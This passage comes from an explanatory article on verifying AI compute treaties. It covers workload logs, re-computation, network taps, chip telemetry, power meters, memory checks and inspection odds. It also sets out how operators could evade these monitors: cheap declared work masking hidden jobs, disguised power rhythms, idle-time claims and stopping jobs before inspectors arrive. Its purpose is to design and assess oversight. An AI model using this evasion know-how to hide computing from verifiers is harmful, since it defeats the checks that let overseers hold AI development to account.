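Such a program is slow, but random sampling keeps the workload small. Cankaya considered a daily check of 3,200 requests to a much larger model, which would have a 96% chance of catching false entries if they made up 0.1% of the log. The arithmetic alone would occupy about three large server processors, and reproducing the rounding would raise that to at least 30. Without the rounding work, the check would take about 0.001% of the computing behind the daily traffic of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models.

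The claim that exact repeatability adds too much overhead therefore looks weak for inference on known Nvidia chips, though Cankaya didn't test training or other makers' chips. Karvonen and colleagues expect approximate checks to remain necessary where providers use varied equipment and their own software. A customer buying from an unfamiliar provider will probably have to accept approximate checks, but a treaty could require operators to log the details that an exact check needs.

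In principle, an operator could avoid re-runs by supplying a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation was done correctly but doesn't reveal the secret inputs. Karvonen and colleagues consider this impractical. They cite a system that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, an answer of 2,000 tokens would take 18 days if every token needed its own proof. But if one proof can cover a finished answer in a single pass, one chip could produce about 107 proofs a day, and three chips could supply the 300 that a verifier needs. Proofs for much larger models would take longer.

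### Keeping the log secret

A workload log would contain some of a company's most valuable secrets, including its models, its training data and its customers' conversations. Portsmouth's operator let inspectors read its classified declarations on site, but an AI company would probably not want inspectors to read its files at all. Commitments keep the files hidden only until someone has to re-run a segment.

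Baker and colleagues would re-run the sampled workloads on a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that each side protects against the other. The verifier provides and operates the machines, so it can trust the results. The company controls the outer room, where it can block radio signals, search people as they leave, and limit how much information goes out. Shavit earlier proposed a neutral cluster for the same purpose.

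Storing conversations is a problem even if the verifier never sees them, since hackers might steal them and some companies promise customers not to keep them. Baker and colleagues suggest deleting files after a few days, letting large customers store their own, or exempting customers who use very little. The verifier could also choose from the fingerprints as they arrive, so that the company has to keep only the chosen files. But a company that learned the choices immediately might change what it did next, for example by repeating a job until the verifier had picked one copy.

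### Who makes the record

In the simplest design, the company's own software produces the log. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, looked for evidence that depends less on the company. They describe six largely independent "layers" for checking large AI projects, meaning those that use thousands of chips for months:

1. security features inside the chips, which sign a record of each job
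2. taps on the network cables between chips or servers
3. sensors that measure things like power use, combined with re-computation of declared jobs
4. programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence agencies.

Each layer is meant to verify compliance on its own, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soon, but they may fail if a government picks loyal staff and tells each of them very little. The technical layers could reveal more, but many of the necessary devices don't exist yet.

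Signed records from the chips would give the clearest view of a job, but they rely on security features with a poor history. Baker and colleagues cite 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in the relevant technologies of the chipmakers Intel and AMD. If AI chips proved insecure, millions of them might need replacing.

A network tap avoids this problem because it is a separate device. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a tap that computes fingerprints of the data passing through the cable. The company keeps a table showing which prompts and answers went into each fingerprint. When the verifier picks a fingerprint, the company sends those prompts and answers to a verification facility, which runs the model again and recreates the original stream of data. The new fingerprint must match the old one, so the re-run must reproduce the data exactly, because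 a single wrong bit changes the whole fingerprint.

The two sides still have to agree on a facility, and rival governments may never trust the same complex chip. A 2026 working draft of a larger tap-based system tries to avoid the need for a chip that both trust. The facility would be inside the company's own data centre but cut off from the internet. Each side would bring a simple computer that it trusted, and a fast machine that neither side trusted would do the re-run. This machine would receive the model and the prompt but not the logged answer, so it couldn't pass the test by copying. Each side's computer would then compare the result with the log, and the company could watch everything that left the facility.

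The draft aims for equipment that companies could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the AI hardware and ideally less than 1%, but nobody has built the whole system. Training would be harder to monitor than inference because the chips exchange far more data during training. The taps would have to surround the entire group of chips or sample some of the very fast connections inside it.

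| Design | Source of the record | Where the re-run happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training record (Choi and colleagues) | The company's software | A facility with suitable chips | Misses small additions of data; doesn't cover reinforcement learning |
| Signed job records (Baker and colleagues) | Security features in the AI chips | The same chips or a trusted cluster | Depends on the chips' security and their maker |
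| Sensors with re-computation (Baker and colleagues) | The company's declarations, compared with power use and other measurements | A trusted cluster | A clever forgery might still match |
| Network taps (*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O*) | A separate device on the cable | A verification facility | Needs exact repeatability; training traffic is very heavy |

Taps are the closest of these to the scales and cameras at Portsmouth, which produced evidence that didn't come from the operator. They are also the least proven, because an operator might find a way to send data round them. Baker and colleagues expect that operators will probably be able to get round all the technical layers until there is much more research, including trials in which experts try to defeat them.

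## Detecting computing left out of the log

An operator could log 10,000 jobs truthfully and run one more without logging it. If the verifier re-ran all 10,000, every result would match the log. Like an undeclared cylinder at an enrichment plant, the unlogged job isn't on the list the verifier samples from.

To find a job missing from the log, the verifier needs an independent estimate of how much computing the chips did. Baker and colleagues call comparing this estimate with the log "compute accounting". If declared jobs account for nearly all the computing, and re-computation supports those declarations, too little is left over for a large hidden job.

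To rule out a smaller hidden job, the verifier has to account for more of the data centre's capacity. A centre with 10,000 H100 chips could do almost 32 training runs of 10^25 calculations in a year, since each needs 314 chips for the whole year. To rule out even one such run, the verifier would have to account for about 97% of the centre's capacity. The verifier would also have to check any idle time the operator claims, because those chips could have been running the hidden job.

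Honest operators can fail this test if they leave repeated calculations out of their count. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. An operator might declare a run of 10^25 calculations when its chips actually did 1.5 × 10^25. The log therefore has to include the repeats.

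### Activity counters

AI chips already measure their own activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips can report every second, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the processor is. None of the nine reveals the model or its data.

Training looks different from inference partly because it uses about three times as much energy for the same amount of text. Both require the model to process the text, but training also requires calculating how to adjust the model, which takes about twice as much computing as the first step.

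Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and taught a program to recognise training. The program was right 98.2% of the time, but it mistook about 3% of other work for training. At that rate, a hall of 10,000 chips doing no training would produce around 300 false alarms at any moment.

They then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the program. It detected at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips, which is encouraging because large runs need thousands of chips. The hardest case was a single chip whose operator had studied an earlier version of the program. The program's accuracy on new disguises of this kind was 43–87%.

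All these results depend on the readings being genuine. A data centre's owner controls the software that reports them and could send the verifier invented numbers. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that the verifier would need tamper-resistant counters, signed readings and protected monitoring software. Until chips have these, activity counters are better suited to a cloud company monitoring its customers than to a government monitoring a rival.

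### Electric power

The verifier can fit its own power sensor outside the chip, so the readings don't pass through the operator's hardware or software. The verifier still has to guard the sensor and make sure the chips have no other source of power.

A sensor clamped to one chip's power cable gives the most detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, taught a program to recognise training from such a sensor's readings with 97% accuracy. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a method that needs no examples of training. The verifier records the current during each kind of declared work, then looks for readings that differ from these recordings.

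Kimpson tested this on one chip running a small language model, with bursts of training lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes hidden among declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 bursts that the recordings captured in full, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, monitoring 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The rate is uncertain because the chip was busy for only about half an hour of the 8.8.

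An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. It could be training, a scientific calculation or work left out of the log by mistake, so someone has to investigate.

The reference recordings are the weak point. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly while the chip was idle, so a verifier would have noticed the mistake. But when training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed the best-hidden training entirely and raised no alarm on declared work. It still flagged ordinary training, so a test using only that would not have exposed the fault. Kimpson concludes that the verifier must witness the recordings and test the monitor with work that closely resembles what it has to catch.

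A meter on the building's power supply is easier to install. The chips in a large training run alternate between heavy calculation and exchanging results, in a cycle of roughly one second, and the building's power use rises and falls with this cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adapts a method from sonar that can follow the cycle as its timing drifts. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the method detected 96% or more of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

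At that rate, an honest site would have about three false alarms a day, since a day has 288 five-minute periods. Combining the whole day's data reduced the chance of a false alarm to about 0.1%. The combined test caught 87% of runs that used the strongest disguise the researchers found, although this disguise could hide training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods. In a small training experiment, the disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to reach the same result.

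These detection rates come from simulated power data, and the researchers largely devised their own model of inference. The method detects any strong, regular rhythm in power use, so it can't by itself distinguish a forbidden run from a permitted one. Batteries between the chips and the meter could flatten the rhythm, but the verifier could meter the batteries too.

### What the electricity bill can't show

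Neither kind of pattern detection measures how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that total energy use gives a poor estimate of this on Nvidia A100 chips, even though every calculation uses energy.

The energy for one calculation varied about 25-fold, depending mainly on how many digits the chip used for each number. Even when the verifier knows the number format, the values in the calculation can change the energy by a factor of two. An operator can therefore do its declared work cheaply, let the verifier assume that it was expensive, and spend the difference on a hidden job. The upper limit on hidden work, as a share of the chip's capacity, is the smaller of two amounts:

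H = min[h(r₁ − r₀)/c + b, (1 − h)g]

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r₁ and r₀ are the most and least energy one declared calculation can take, and c is the least that a hidden one can take. The allowance b covers uncertainty about the chip's idle power, and g is how much faster the hidden work can run than the declared work. The first amount is how much hidden work the energy readings allow, and the second is how much fits in the chip's spare time.

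The measured values were 2.19, 1.10 and 0.51 picojoules for r₁, r₀ and c, with b about 0.26 and g equal to 2. An operator can hide the most work by declaring work that uses 42% of the chip's capacity. Both amounts are then about 1.16, so the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity. This can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a simpler number format that runs twice as fast.

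Operators may be unable to reach this limit, since it assumes the best case for cheating in every respect. But the researchers constructed schedules that hid 41% of a chip's capacity while using the same energy as honest work. Extra knowledge lowers the limit, as the table shows. Each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work it can't rule out, as a share of capacity |
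|---|---|
| The declared work ran, in the declared number format | 116% |
| The energy the declared work needs, from re-running it at a known chip speed | 34% |
| Hidden calculations cost at least as much as those in the language-model work tested | 7.1% |
| The chip was warm and in use, which narrows its idle power | 5.9% |

Verifiers have no practical way yet to confirm the chip's speed from outside, so the results below the first row are conditional on that speed being confirmed. Even 5.9% is too much for the 10,000-chip data centre, because it equals the output of 590 chips, if the percentage holds for newer models, and 314 are enough for the forbidden run. Verifiers can use energy totals to show that a declared workload is far too small for the electricity used, but not to account for the computing to within 3%.

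### Network traffic and memory

A hidden job needs code and data, and someone eventually has to collect the result. The network taps in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* could help detect such a job by showing whether the declared jobs explain all the traffic in and out of a cluster. The taps don't measure the amount of computing, and nobody knows their error rate because the device is still a schematic design. Both sides would also have to be satisfied that no data could leave by a route the taps miss, such as on a drive carried out by hand.

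Taps should work better against hidden training than against hidden inference. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills 140 GB. If an approximate check left room for 2.5 GB of hidden data a day, as in the earlier example of a trillion-token service, sending the model out would take 56 days, while a one-megabyte report written by a hidden model could be sent in 35 seconds.

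Memory checks instead test whether the chip has room for another job. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji et al., 2026) proposes filling part of a chip's memory with random data and querying the chip about it at random moments. To answer quickly, the chip must still hold the data. Suppose the data fill 30 GB, and the chip can read its own memory at 3,000 GB a second but outside memory at only 60 GB a second. Reading all the data takes a hundredth of a second if they are still on the chip, and half a second if the operator has moved them to outside memory to make room.

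The method suits chips that the operator has declared idle, because the verifier can fill nearly all their memory. On a working chip, the declared job needs much of the memory, and the verifier has to know how much. Monfared and colleagues also tested timed puzzles that compete with other work for the processor. On one older chip, the puzzles took longer when a language model was running, and longer still with a bigger model. But running the puzzles continuously uses a lot of power.

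The verifier has to trust only its own clock and the assumption that nothing else can answer as fast. It doesn't have to trust the chip or the computer that controls it. But Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as heuristic indicators of use, not proof. A fast answer shows only that the data stayed in place, not what the rest of the chip was doing.

### Catching a 30-day job

Inspectors could instead arrive unannounced and examine what the chips are running. If a hidden job runs for 30 days of the year, a visit on a random date misses it with probability 335/365. By the same calculation as for undeclared enrichment, the chance that at least one visit coincides with the job is 64% for twelve independent visits and 95% for 35. The operator can lower these odds by using more chips for less time. If it can finish the same job in three days on ten times as many chips, twelve visits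 have a 9% chance of coinciding with it, and reaching 95% would take 363 visits, or about one a day.

An inspection can take place during an unlogged job and still miss it, and this is where the nuclear scheme transfers worst to computing. Workers need time to disconnect and remove a uranium cylinder, and the pipework or the cameras may show what they did. An operator can stop a computing job in seconds, while the inspectors are still at the gate. If the operator hid the job this way half the time, twelve visits would have a 40% chance of catching the 30-day job, and if the operator always hid it, no number of visits would catch it.

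The inspectors therefore need a continuous, sealed record of the chips' activity that began before they arrived. A longer record lets each visit cover more time. If a recorder always holds the previous 30 days, the three-day job appears in the record from its start until 30 days after it ends, or 33 days in all. Twelve random visits then have a 68% chance of finding it in the record, compared with a 9% chance of catching it while it runs. If the recorder keeps the whole year, one visit at the end of the year is enough to collect the evidence.

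A meter on the whole building, taking 20 four-byte readings a second, would produce about 2.5 GB a year, which is easy to store. Sensors on every chip would need far more storage. Kimpson's equipment took about 200,000 readings a second, which at two bytes each comes to roughly a terabyte per chip every 30 days. At the $45 per terabyte that Baker and colleagues assumed for stored conversations, storing 30 days of readings would cost about $47 per chip, or about 0.1% of the price of a $50,000 chip.

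With such a record, inspectors no longer need to arrive while a job is running, but they must check that the sensor is genuine, that its seals are intact, and that nobody has added a cable that bypasses it. They must also treat a gap in the record as a discrepancy, since an operator could otherwise stage a power cut whenever it wanted to hide a job. Random dates still matter, because an operator that knew the date of the next visit could bypass the sensor and restore everything before the inspectors arrived.

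The record increases the chance that evidence of the job exists, but someone still has to recognise that evidence. If only 70% of such jobs can be recognised from the sensor's data, even a perfect record for the year gives at most a 70% chance of detection.

### Chips that were never registered

All this applies only to chips the verifier knows about. An operator could also put unregistered chips in a building it never declared. Inspectors who visit only declared sites cannot find them, however often they go, and neither can sensors at those sites. For this reason, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* excludes undeclared chips from its scope.

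The best starting point is the chipmakers' sales records. If they show a million chips delivered and the register contains 985,000, someone has to account for the other 15,000. This check works only if the chipmakers report honestly. It is weaker for chips sold before the register began, and weakest for a country that makes its own. Smuggled chips are a problem even when the maker's total is right, because comparing it with the register shows that chips are missing but not where they went. Smugglers may have taken 100,000 chips into China in 2024, and that many H100s in one place could do 10^25 calculations in a little over a day.

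A site of that size would be hard to conceal. At about 1.4 kW per chip, including cooling and the rest of the server, 100,000 chips need 140 MW. Grid operators would know about the connection unless the site generated its own power, and satellite images could show construction, cooling equipment and any new substation. But a large data centre used for ordinary business can look much the same from above, so this evidence does little more than identify places to ask about.

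The 314 chips that could finish a 10^25 run in a year would fit in about 40 servers and need about 0.44 MW, which an ordinary commercial building might use. Inspectors are unlikely to pick them out from electricity records or satellite images. People who bought, installed or used the chips might reveal them, which is why Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowers and staff interviews as separate layers of verification. But a tip about a building is of limited use if inspectors may enter only declared sites. An agreement would also need to let them visit suspected sites, which governments would probably resist more than routine visits.

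### Every hidden job, or only the large ones?

Designers of verification systems disagree about how much hidden computing the systems have to prevent. Some believe a rival government will use its best hackers and engineers against any such system, so a single weakness could defeat it. They think verification isn't ready until not even one job can be hidden from it.

The opposing argument uses an idea from cryptography, Aumann and Lindell's "covert adversary", a party that is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught. A government that stays in an agreement while breaking it fits that description. It can't try one method after another, because the first failure may expose it. It also has to avoid discovery for as long as the job lasts, while the verifier needs only one sensor, inspector or employee to reveal the job. If a hidden job had a 10% chance of being discovered each day, independently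 of the other days, the chance of discovering it within 30 days would be 96%.

The argument is persuasive for large, long jobs, but much depends on whether the chances of detection are independent. In the simulated power data, 13% of the runs with the strongest disguise went undetected for a whole day, and Kimpson and colleagues found that watching longer with the same test would not have helped for nearly all of those. A disguise that works one day may well work the next. A government could also rehearse on its own copy of the equipment and use a disguise only once it worked reliably. Adding a different kind of evidence, such as network taps or whistleblowers, therefore helps more than adding days of the same evidence.

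Deterrence also depends on how much a cheat could gain. By the reasoning of the inspection games, a government that valued a secret model at ten times the penalty for discovery would be deterred only if the chance of detection exceeded 91%. Discovery must also lead to a penalty. A government caught by one odd reading can blame a malfunction, much as a fuel plant can blame a typing error. The parties would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate an alarm and when an unexplained one counts as a violation.

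For a limit on large training runs, the better standard seems to be only to make large hidden jobs too risky, because such runs need many chips for a long time and leave several kinds of evidence. That standard would not be good enough for a ban on something a few dozen chips could do in an afternoon. Negotiators therefore have to choose the limit and the means of checking it together, because nobody could verify a limit set too low.
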